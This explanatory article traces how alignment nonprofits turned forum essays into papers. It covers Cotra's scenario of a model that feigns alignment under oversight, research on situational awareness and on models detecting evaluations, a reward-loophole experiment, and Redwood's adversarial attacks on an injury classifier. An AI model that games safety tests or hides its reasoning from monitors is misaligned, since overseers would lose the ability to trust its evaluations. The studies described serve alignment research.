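# How Alignment Nonprofits Turn Informal Research Agendas into Published Papers

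## Which organisations turn forum ideas into papers, and why?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what their developers and users intend, including systems that may one day outperform people at most tasks. Many of the field's central ideas first appeared as essays on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum (together, the Forum), rather than in journals or at conferences. The essays often included no experiments and had not been reviewed by outside experts. Since about 2021, a handful of small organisations, most of them nonprofits, have used some of these essays as starting points for experiments on working models and written up the results as papers. The main ones are Redwood Research, FAR.AI, Apollo Research, EleutherAI and Truthful AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked mostly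 on theory and published much less in formal venues.

### Where alignment research appears

LessWrong is a general discussion site about reasoning, science and AI that dates from 2009. The Alignment Forum, which has a narrower focus, launched on 29 October 2018 after a beta version that July. It replaced an older site for mathematical work on AI agents, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. One team runs both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on a shared database. Anything new on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, as the administrators explain in the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. A LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it.

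The AI Alignment Forum's administrators gave their reasons for using a website instead of a journal in a 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* They called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not yet settled on shared problems and methods, and thought such a field would gain most from immediate publication, ratings by many readers and easy linking. Their rule of thumb was that anything a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab belonged on the site. That is a much lower bar than a journal's, since colleagues will discuss unfinished ideas. In the forum's first three years, several hundred researchers contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

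The Alignment Forum strictly limits who can post. In 2021 only 50 to 100 members could post without review, and working professionally on alignment did not guarantee membership. Everyone else could submit a post and wait a few days for a decision, or publish on LessWrong and hope the post would be promoted. In the LessWrong discussion *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, an academic complained that the moderators treated LessWrong as a stepping stone to the Alignment Forum. A forum administrator replied that the team "basically never" invites people without a long record of good alignment work. Because the forum selects mainly by person, an unknown researcher with a strong experiment may find a conference more open if it judges papers anonymously.

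The other venues are the usual ones in academic machine learning. arXiv is a free server for preprints, which are papers that authors post publicly before peer review or without seeking it. Workshops are small events, usually a day long, attached to a conference. The main conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have the prestige in machine learning that journals have in most sciences.

| Venue | Speed | Gatekeeping | Usual readers | Citability |
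|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | At once for members; a few days for others who submit to the Alignment Forum | Administrators and members decide who posts directly and what to promote | Alignment researchers and interested amateurs | A web link; scholarly indexes skip most posts |
| arXiv | Usually a few working days | Moderators check topic and form but do not referee | Anyone who follows machine learning | A permanent identifier that scholarly indexes pick up |
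| Workshop | Roughly one to two months | Volunteers give a light review | Specialists in one topic | Limited; most workshop papers stay out of the conference proceedings |
| Main conference | Roughly three to five months to a decision | Several anonymous reviewers; typically a quarter to a third of submissions get in | Machine-learning researchers at large | A place in the proceedings, which hiring and grant committees recognise |

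How citable work is depends partly on the reputation of the place where it appears. The academic who complained about membership had written a review of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) and did not want it to appear only on LessWrong. The academic worried that newcomers would take LessWrong for a forum about rationality, and that this would affect how a general academic audience saw the review, whatever its quality.

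A single piece of work often passes through several of these venues. Evans, the director of Truthful AI, keeps a public list of papers. As of September 2025, it included 17 papers dated 2023 or later. Seven had been accepted at main conferences and ten were preprints, several only a few months old. A separate list on the same page gives the blog posts that accompanied the papers, many under the same title. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper on models that become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, appears both as a post and as an oral presentation at ICML.

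### What an informal agenda looks like

An informal agenda is a research programme that states a problem and proposes some directions in essays or posts rather than a formal paper. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, discussed a short example in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt had also published the idea as a project proposal.

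Current language models mostly work through hard problems in written text, their "chain of thought", which people can read. Future models might reason instead in long strings of numbers that nobody can read, which researchers nickname "neuralese". People would then lose their easiest way to check what a model is considering and why. Greenblatt proposed training a decoder to translate the numbers back into high-level thoughts, somewhat as a machine can learn to translate between two languages without a dictionary. Models at the time did little long reasoning of this kind, so Greenblatt suggested other ways to test the idea. Researchers could look for short bursts of multi-step reasoning inside a model's calculation of a single word, or try to decode messages that a model hides in ordinary text. They could also use the few experimental models that other researchers had already trained to reason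 in numbers.

The spoken version makes the problem and the motive clear, but it doesn't specify which model to use, which data, or what score counts as success, all of which a conference reviewer would want to know. Greenblatt said, "It's unclear which of these directions are most promising." Somebody has to choose one and spend months on it, and in 2021 there were few people to do so.

### The shortage of experimenters around 2021

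Before Redwood, Shlegeris had worked on MIRI's main technical project. By 2021, he recalls, MIRI had more or less given up that research. MIRI had been the best-known alignment organisation for well over a decade, but since 2018 it had kept its results internal unless it decided to release them, so outsiders could not easily continue its work. Beyond MIRI, he remembers scattered academics and graduate students. The students who worried about AI systems taking control generally had supervisors who did not share that worry or had not thought hard about the arguments.

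Companies did not fill the gap either. OpenAI and DeepMind had only small safety teams, and Anthropic had only just started. Anthropic and Redwood were competing for some of the same recruits, and Shlegeris wanted Redwood to become the default place for safety researchers to work. He thinks so few people were working on safety that many small, easy experiments had not been done. He recalls a period when he and his colleagues thought ARC's theoretical work might produce the outline of a solution within months, but it did not.

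This is one founder's memory, and it probably understates the universities' role a little. Two academic centres, one at Oxford and one at UC Berkeley, were already doing alignment research. In 2021 Evans, then at Oxford, and two co-authors published TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common human misconceptions. Still, FAR.AI's founders described much the same shortage. When the Fund for Alignment Research, as FAR.AI was then called, announced itself in July 2022, three of its four leaders were doctoral students and the fourth had just finished a doctorate. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no institution through which to hire them, while plenty of capable people wanted to work on safety but had no way into the field.

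Their solution was "a technical team as a service". The fund would recruit, train and manage engineers, then lend them free to researchers who already had an agenda. If there were too few engineers, the fund would choose the agendas it considered most promising. To address the hiring problem, Redwood ran a three-week machine-learning bootcamp in December 2021, which brought about 40 people to Berkeley. Shlegeris says roughly 70 per cent of the motive was to help people who already wanted to do safety work get jobs in it and do them well.

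### The organisations

EleutherAI is the oldest of the five experimental groups. It began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open alternative to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI offered only through a controlled interface. It became a nonprofit institute in early 2023, with backing from companies such as Hugging Face and Stability AI. In 2025, roughly five of its people worked on safety research.

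Redwood Research is a nonprofit that started in mid-2021 with about six technical staff and had around ten people in 2025. Its main early funder was Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which had given it over $9.4 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Redwood Research*.

FAR.AI spent its first months under another charity's legal umbrella, then incorporated as a US tax-exempt nonprofit in October 2022 (*We are committed to transparency*). By December 2023 it had outgrown the lending model, with 12 full-time staff, 13 academic papers and a portfolio of its own projects, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). It later reported over $30 million in commitments for 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others, and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

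Apollo Research is no longer a nonprofit. It introduced itself in May 2023 with an agenda on AI deception, in which a model appears aligned but isn't, and hides this from its overseers (Apollo Research, 2023). The charity Rethink Priorities held its funds at that stage, and Apollo had not yet decided whether to become a nonprofit or a company with a public purpose. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million for startup costs (Good Ventures, *Apollo Research*, 2023) and about $2.2 million more the next year (Good Ventures, *Apollo Research*, 2024). Good Ventures is a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Apollo had about 20 staff in 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public aim (Apollo Research, 2026). It said demand for its safety tests was growing faster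 than a nonprofit could meet. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, and philanthropy still pays for part of its research and governance work.

Truthful AI is the smallest, with about three permanent staff in 2025 and a changing set of junior collaborators. Evans runs it as an independent nonprofit from Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, according to the *Truthful AI* page of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Good Ventures lists a grant of over $1 million to support the group when it was new, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

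The theory groups include two nonprofits, MIRI and ARC. MIRI, founded in 2000 and based in Berkeley, had about ten researchers before it wound down most of its technical work in 2024 and turned to public advocacy. ARC had two researchers at the start of 2022, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu.

These groups could exist partly because Open Philanthropy already took the Forum's arguments seriously and was willing to pay for salaries and computing before there was a publication record to judge. As a result, one grantmaker's view of which agendas mattered had a lot of influence over which ones researchers tested.

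### Four readerships

Forum readers were the first audience. They know the vocabulary and usually care most about how an experiment bears on a threat model (an explicit account of how an AI system could come to cause harm). Academic machine-learning researchers mostly lack that background, and many will never read LessWrong. They want a method they can reproduce and a fair comparison with earlier work. FAR.AI tried to reach them early through events, which had drawn more than 160 machine-learning researchers by the end of 2023.

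Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are a smaller audience with more direct power, because they can change how a model is trained or tested before release. FAR.AI lists consulting and pre-release testing for frontier developers among its ways of getting research adopted, in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, and it charges for this work to avoid subsidising private companies. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024 and ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. For both organisations, a frontier lab can be a reader, a customer and the maker of the model under study at once, which is a good reason to ask who commissioned a given result.

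Governments came last, and they want to know whether a danger is real and what a rule could require of a developer. Few officials have time for a conference paper. Apollo Research briefed the EU's AI Office and the US Congress in 2024. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it announced that it would open a Washington office that June, citing a sharp rise in interest from the US government. By the end of September, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had testified before the Senate on misaligned AI.

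## How does an argument on a forum become an experiment?

To test an idea like Greenblatt's decoder, researchers first have to operationalise it, which means replacing a concept with something they can measure. For arguments about future AI systems, the work usually goes like this:

1. Write out the argument as a chain of causes, so that each link is a claim that could be false on its own.
2. Pick a link that researchers can test on models they already have.
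3. Choose a proxy, meaning a behaviour they can score that stands in for the link.
4. Build the training data and the test questions, with controls that rule out duller explanations.
5. Work out what the score implies about the original argument.

One argument that went through all five steps concerns a model that can detect when people are testing it. If the model behaves well only during tests, a good test result is weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

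### The argument

Ajeya Cotra told the argument as a story in her 2022 Alignment Forum essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex on many hard tasks, using human ratings as rewards. Alex becomes a skilled planner. It also learns that it is a machine-learning model and comes to understand how its designers think and train it. Cotra calls this "situational awareness". Because human raters make systematic mistakes, deceit sometimes earns a higher rating than honesty. Alex therefore learns to look safe while people control it and to stop when their control slips.

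Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the strongest model it can, that the training method keeps working at very high levels of ability, and that the company takes only obvious precautions. She considers this exact scenario very unlikely but expects the main conclusions to hold in more realistic versions.

The part about testing is roughly the following causal chain. A model learns from text about how developers test models. It recognises that it is being tested, works out which answers will pass, and gives them. The developers release it, and it then behaves differently. This last step also requires the model to have goals its developers did not intend and to be able to plan far ahead.

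### Choosing a link

In 2023 Evans and seven co-authors wanted to forecast when models would become situationally aware. Their paper, *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), begins with a definition. A situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. They illustrate the last condition with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia. He could read in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine and still not take it, because he does not know that he is Brad Pitt.

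An appendix states the definition in formal logic. A model "knows" a statement if it answers yes to every wording of the question "Is this statement true?" The self-knowledge condition becomes a behavioural rule that whenever the model knows which output would earn the highest reward, it produces that output. This changes the concept a little, because a model that knew the highest-reward output but gave another would not count as situationally aware. The appendix claims only that the definition can be formalised, not that this version is especially good.

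The researchers thought that the base models of the time, which had learned only to predict text, had weak situational awareness at best. A direct test would probably have produced only low scores, with no trend to extrapolate. They chose instead to study "out-of-context reasoning", an ability that the scenario needs and that should improve smoothly as models grow. By this they meant using facts from training that the prompt hints at but does not state. For example, a model trained on a paper about a safety test would need this ability to exploit that information if it were later given the test without any mention of the paper.

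The model also had to recall and exploit the paper without writing out its reasoning, because overseers could read a plan in a visible chain of thought and stop the model.

### The chatbot test

The team invented seven chatbots with animal names and gave each a single task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark responds to a country with its international calling code, and Quokka replies to everything with the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers then finetuned GPT-3 (trained the existing model further) on a small set of documents that described the chatbots but included no examples of them doing their tasks. The test prompt gave a question and the name Pangolin, and the model had to answer in German, although the prompt never mentioned German.

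The first version of the experiment failed. After finetuning on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6 per cent, against 2 per cent without finetuning, a difference that "Taken out of Context" attributes to noise in the grading. The researchers then had ChatGPT write 300 paraphrases of each description, because real training text repeats a fact in many wordings. Accuracy rose to 17 per cent, and to about 37 per cent when they also added worked examples from three other chatbots that were not part of the test. With worked examples but no paraphrases, the model did no better than it had without finetuning.

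Scores varied widely between the tasks in these averages. With the paraphrases and worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model got Quokka's stock sentence right essentially every time and the calling codes about 60 per cent of the time. With the standard prompt, it scored zero on Pangolin's German, the example the paper uses to explain the idea.

A harder version referred to the chatbot only by its maker, as "Latent's AI assistant", so the model had to combine two documents. The best score was 9 per cent. But with one particular prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless they had linked the two facts.

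Another experiment came closer to Cotra's story. The team trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, by trial and error to write one-sentence film reviews as Pangolin, with this reward for each reply *y*:

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × german(y)

Sentiment runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review is, and the second term is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. The questions were in English, so a model was very unlikely to find the German bonus by chance. Before this stage, one group of models had been trained on descriptions of all the chatbots, and a control group on the same documents except those about Pangolin. The control models never found the bonus and levelled off at a reward of about 0.95. The other models were soon answering in German 88 per cent of the time, with an average reward of 9.16. Each group had 50 training runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

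The text a model was trained on beforehand therefore determined which loophole it found. However, the prompt named Pangolin, and the model had many rounds of reward to settle on German. In the original argument, the model has to recognise the test and pass it the first time it sees it.

### Back to the argument

Berglund and colleagues were careful about the last step. They compared their set-up with the dangerous case in roughly these terms:

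| | Chatbot experiment | Scenario in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Something simple, such as replying in German | A complex test of whether the model is aligned |
| Source of information | Descriptions in a small finetuning set, paraphrased many times | Papers, posts and code, rare within a vast training set |
| Likely aim of the model | Predicting the next word accurately | Gaining power by pretending to be aligned |
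| Main difficulty | Artificial data and little training | Unreliable sources, and telling a test from real use |

They wrote that even scores near 100 per cent would not have shown a dangerous form of situational awareness. The experiment did show that models can sometimes act on facts that were only described in their training text, and that larger models do it better. Part of that improvement probably reflects greater general competence, since larger models also did better when the instructions were in the prompt. This makes the trend an unreliable basis for forecasting when models will be able to game a real safety test.

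### From stated facts to scattered hints

In the chatbot test, the training documents stated the key fact outright. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact that no single document contains. The motive was also different. Developers might delete dangerous knowledge from the training data to make a model safer, but this would work less well if the model could reconstruct it from hints.

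In the best known of their five tasks, the researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and hidden ones, such as Paris or Lagos, which appeared only under code names like "City 50337". They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden city, so that the model could not identify it from a near neighbour, and added noise to the distances so that the model could not match memorised figures. When they then asked the model to name the hidden city, it was right 56 per cent of the time on average. It could often pick out the city's local food as well.

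A model might often say "Paris" regardless of what it had learned, so the researchers also asked about the other code names and counted how often it gave the same answer. As a further comparison, they put up to 200 of the training documents directly into the prompt, and the model did worse. It had therefore probably worked out the city during finetuning rather than by recalling the documents when asked.

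Another task used coins that landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling the two apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were poor at stating the exact bias, but the probabilities they gave to each answer identified the right coin for 22 of 24 finetuned GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models performed erratically on harder tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to show the ability where it would matter for safety.

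Later experiments examined what models learn about their own behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes several. After finetuning on insecure code, a model could report that the code it writes is insecure, though nobody had trained it to describe itself. Training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it act in general as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The work on emergent misalignment is part of the same line of research.

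The term has also become less tied to testing. In the March 2026 primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans applies it to any conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the model's context. His example is a model that can immediately name the winner of the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. In the reading list's section on multi-step internal reasoning, Evans recommends starting with recent blog posts by Redwood's Greenblatt, which he calls a notable update on past work.

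### When the proxy is narrower than the concept

The chatbot test doesn't measure the part of situational awareness that the Brad Pitt example was meant to explain. A model can play seven different chatbots, none of which is itself, without any idea of what it is. Anyone who saw only the paper's subtitle, "On measuring situational awareness in LLMs", could easily think the paper measured more than it did.

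A well-chosen control can help a proxy measure its intended concept more closely. Evans described one to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology* (2025). His group wanted to know whether models can introspect, which they took to mean having access to facts about themselves that others lack. They asked a model questions such as whether its next number in a random sequence would be odd or even. They finetuned that model to predict its own answers, and a second model, on the same data, to predict the first model's answers. If the first model did better on new kinds of question, it presumably had some access that the second lacked. Evans said the experiments cost perhaps $50,000.

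Filan objected that predicting your own choice in an imagined situation sounds more like self-simulation than introspection. Evans thought the questions were reasonable for testing privileged access, but conceded they were not the most interesting. Researchers would ultimately like models to report their goals.

Evans and other colleagues then tested situational awareness more directly. The workshop paper *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* (Laine, Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested whether a model could tell if a piece of text came from pretraining, finetuning, testing or real use. Only the most capable models beat chance. The full Situational Awareness Dataset followed in 2024, with seven task categories and more than 12,000 questions by Evans's count. According to the LessWrong post *Exploring out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) fine-tuning*, one of its tests requires a model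 to distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, which is much closer to the link in Cotra's argument than answering in German is.

Models have since improved enough to make the detour less necessary. In 2025 Needham and colleagues, including Apollo's Hobbhahn, reported that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures the same ability in frontier models. Detecting a test is only part of the argument, since a model could recognise every test and behave no differently.

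A proxy can also become too broad as other researchers adopt the concept. *AwarenessBench* (2026) covers 15 abilities under four kinds of awareness. One question under situational awareness is whether the model's answer will probably be used to evaluate its capabilities, which fits Cotra's meaning well. But that category also includes drawing causal inferences from a passage of text, which a model could do without knowing that it is a model.

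### When readers take up a result for another reason

Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland first encountered the best-known result from this line of work as a nuisance while working on the chatbot test. They noticed that models learned facts in one direction only. A model that had learned that a certain man was mayor of a town could not name him when asked who the town's mayor was. *Taken out of context* mentions this among its limitations, as a reason to vary word order in the training data.

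Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) published the follow-up, *The Reversal Curse*, the same month. They finetuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Some facts put the name first and others the description. The team included 30 paraphrases of each fact and, for a separate set of celebrities, gave the facts in both orders, so that the model had a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed.

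| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A model might have partly learned the reversed fact without being able to produce it. The researchers therefore checked the probability it gave to the correct name, which was no higher than for a random name from the same set. The result was the same with other model sizes, another model family and a larger dataset.

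"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real people. The model could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the test on invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have learned to withhold information about private individuals.

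People soon cited the result in debates about whether language models reason. The paper partly invited this by offering "a basic failure of logical deduction" as one way to see the finding. But it also contains the main objection, which is that GPT-4 can infer "B is A" perfectly well if "A is B" is in the prompt. The failure concerns how training stores facts, so it is poor evidence that models cannot reason about facts in their prompts. The paper adds that models learn to predict what people would write, which makes it hard to test directly what a model has deduced.

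Other researchers tried to fix the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) raised the concern that it limits models where factual accuracy matters, and traced it partly to the training objective. GLM, which was trained with a different objective from Llama's, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed facts.

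The finding was mildly reassuring for the original safety argument at the time, because a model that had read in a paper that a certain test uses certain questions might not recall the test when given those questions. But the reassurance is limited, since large training sets often state the same fact in both orders, and fixes like Meta's would remove the obstacle altogether. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested relations such as equality and inequality, with the premises appearing only in training. Models mostly beat chance, including on symmetry, the property at issue in the Reversal Curse, but were still inconsistent.

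Among the offshoots, *The Reversal Curse* appeared at ICLR, and *Connecting the Dots* and the Situational Awareness Dataset appeared at NeurIPS. *Taken out of context*, which addressed the forum argument most directly, is still a preprint on Evans's list.

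## What came of Redwood Research's first papers?

Redwood Research's first project tested whether researchers could train an AI system to almost never make one kind of mistake. The idea came from Paul Christiano of ARC. His 2019 essay *Worst-case guarantees* had discussed adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail and then training the model on them.

Christiano shared Cotra's worry that a model might behave well only until it got a real opportunity to do harm. Developers could simulate such opportunities, see whether the model misbehaved, and correct it before release. He hoped the leading AI companies would eventually have whole departments doing this, and thought teams of 20 or more people were realistic within ten years. He warned Forum readers that he might be biased in the project's favour, since he had proposed it and sat on Redwood's board.

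### A filter for fictional injuries

When Redwood started work in August 2021, nobody had a treacherous model to practise on, so the team chose a harmless stand-in. Its system would read three sentences of a story and add one more without introducing a physical injury to any character. The team used injuries to represent catastrophes because ordinary people can recognise an injury and fairly small models can handle the task. It originally aimed to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury.

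*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of two models. The generator, a language model finetuned on fan fiction, proposed a sentence, and a smaller model, the classifier, scored how likely the sentence was to involve an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator produced another. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, had come from OpenAI's alignment team, according to AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022).

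Fan fiction made the definition of injury surprisingly awkward. Redwood's rules excluded damage to skeletons and robots, so the people labelling the data had to ask about vampires and the Terminator. An early version of the generator had read almost nothing but stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider, because the team had picked its training files in alphabetical order. Asked for a character's name, it answered "Alex" about 70 per cent of the time. Scott Alexander described the project for general readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*

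The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 passages that contractors had labelled, and treated every "unsure" as an injury.

Then came three rounds of attack, with retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but got a low score from the classifier. This produced about 1,500 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier, about 12,500 in all.
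3. Contractors rewrote injurious passages with the help of a special tool, which added about 4,900 more.

The rewriting tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool offered plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. The contractor had to get the score below 5 per cent while keeping the injury in the text.

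For the final tests, the team replaced this 5 per cent limit with a much stricter threshold for each version of the classifier, including the original. It chose the strictest threshold at which raters still preferred the filtered sentence to the unfiltered one at least 48 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality. These thresholds were around 0.2 per cent, so the system rejected any sentence whose injury score from the classifier was higher than that. This ruled out more than half of what the generator proposed, but raters hardly noticed because the generator could try again.

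The task differs from Christiano's original worry because a classifier that misses an injury has usually misunderstood the passage, whereas the model he had in mind would understand it and wait for an opportunity to misbehave. He thought this difference made the project perhaps half as useful, but still worth doing.

### What the attacks changed

Ziegler and colleagues compared the classifier from before the attacks with the one trained on all three rounds:

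| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in a random test | 2 | 2 |
| Safe passages wrongly rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The random test used about 100,000 new passages. Adversarial training made no visible difference on this test because the strict threshold alone removed nearly every injury. Each classifier missed only two or three injuries, so the test was also too small to reveal anything less than a dramatic change.

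After the extra training, people trying to fool the classifier took about twice as long to succeed. The final version caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions, and most of the examples that still fooled it had also fooled those versions. The training had therefore fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. In the worst of ten examples against the first classifier, one character tells another to look at his hand and adds, "It's your only one!" The worst example against the final classifier only implies that a character's father had died at some point. This is weak evidence because a single researcher rated just ten examples per classifier.

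The project had aimed for much more than a doubling. Anyone with the tool could still expect to get a description of an injury past the filter within half an hour.

### The announcement and the correction

Redwood announced the paper on the Forum in May 2022, presenting the results as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive AI. It emphasised that a contractor with the rewriting tool could find a failure for about $8, whereas finding one by labelling random passages would cost about $10,000.

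Readers quickly saw the problems. One asked whether "this whole thing" had worked, because he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and saw only a doubling. Ziegler replied that the team had made real progress on defence but that he had also hoped for more. Another reader pointed out that the comparison with random sampling was unfair, because contractors without the tool would also find failures much faster than random sampling. Redwood later timed contractors with and without the tool, as shown in the table, and found that the tool made them 1.5 to 1.7 times faster. The announcement had suggested a factor of a thousand, and Ziegler had guessed about ten in the comments. He still expected a larger benefit for more blatant injuries, which Redwood did not measure.

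In September 2022 Redwood published a second post on what it had learned. Redwood said the tone of the first had been too positive, apologised for giving a misleading impression, and added a notice to the top of the original. The team had fallen "well short" of its target. Adversarial training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor eliminated blatant failures. One researcher took about 40 minutes with the tool to produce a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.1 per cent chance of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass.

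Redwood also questioned the doubling itself in its September post. Many contractors had found a trick that worked and used it repeatedly, and the team had updated the classifier only once during the final round. The classifier might therefore have learned to recognise the contractors' style without becoming more reliable in general. Redwood had also told the contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. Redwood did not regard this as proof that adversarial training fails, since a better-run project might have done better.

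For future work, the team wanted tasks in which only a competent model could cause a catastrophe. A larger model would have done better on the injury task just by understanding stories better, which would be little evidence about whether it could be trusted.

Part of the overstatement remains in the NeurIPS proceedings, where the abstract by Ziegler and colleagues reports a "tripling" of the time needed to find a failure without the tool. The final preprint reports an increase from 20 to 44 minutes, a factor of 2.2, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.5. Someone who reads only the proceedings will see the stronger claim and won't learn of the September post.

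Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed the episode in their 2026 podcast. Shlegeris, who had not been closely involved in writing the announcement, said competing with Anthropic for staff had put Redwood under strong pressure to look competent. At the time he thought Anthropic was overselling itself to recruits and felt he had to compete on those terms. He now thinks this was foolish and that Redwood should have insisted on accuracy and attracted the people who care about it. Several people complained about the announcement, and he found the criticism from Holden Karnofsky, a Redwood board member, the most helpful.

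Shlegeris also regrets the size of the project, which occupied all of Redwood's technical staff for about six months and four people after that. He wishes they had assumed their first machine-learning paper would go badly and started with a one-month project, so that their mistakes would have wasted less time. He would also have set a lower bar for success and published sooner. He called injuries in fan fiction a "dumb and fake definition of failure", and he thinks the paper had little influence on the classifiers that AI companies later built.

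His account is plausible, but he gave it several years later, and Anthropic's side is missing. The pressure to impress recruits also doesn't explain why the project itself fell short.

### A circuit for finishing a sentence

In late 2021, while the injury filter still seemed to be going well, Redwood started a second line of research, on interpretability. Anthropic had shared unpublished work on the subject, and Shlegeris thought it would suit his mathematical strengths. He recalls that his main contribution to the best-known result was telling a colleague to "find the biggest circuit ever". A circuit is the set of components inside a model that together produce a particular behaviour.

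Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They studied unfinished sentences that first mention two people, say Mary and John visiting a shop, and then mention John again as he hands a drink to somebody. The next word should be "Mary". The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. To measure how strong the preference was, the researchers used

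logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before it converts the scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary".

The researchers concentrated on GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. To find out which heads mattered, they ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output, along one route through the network, with its output for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the model was relying on that route. They called this method path patching. They first found the heads that directly affected the final answer, then worked backwards to the heads that affected those, and so on.

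The main steps they found are simple enough to state in words:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared in the sentence.
2. Other heads use this to steer later heads away from both occurrences of "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The researchers tested the last step separately. When they fed names through the three name movers, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

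The full circuit had 26 heads of seven kinds, and some were hard to make sense of. A few made the correct answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. Others did almost nothing until the researchers disabled the name movers, then took over their role. These backup heads are a problem for the whole approach, because researchers usually learn what a part does by removing it, and here removing some heads changed what others did.

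Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit performed the task about as well as the whole model (faithfulness), included everything the model uses for the task (completeness), and included nothing irrelevant (minimality). Their circuit did better than a simpler one, but it failed the most demanding tests. It also left out the MLPs, the layers between the attention heads, although the model couldn't do the task at all when all of them except the first were disabled. The paper is therefore a detailed account of how the attention heads contribute to one narrow behaviour, and the team acknowledges its gaps. They also wrote a Forum post on the lessons of the work.

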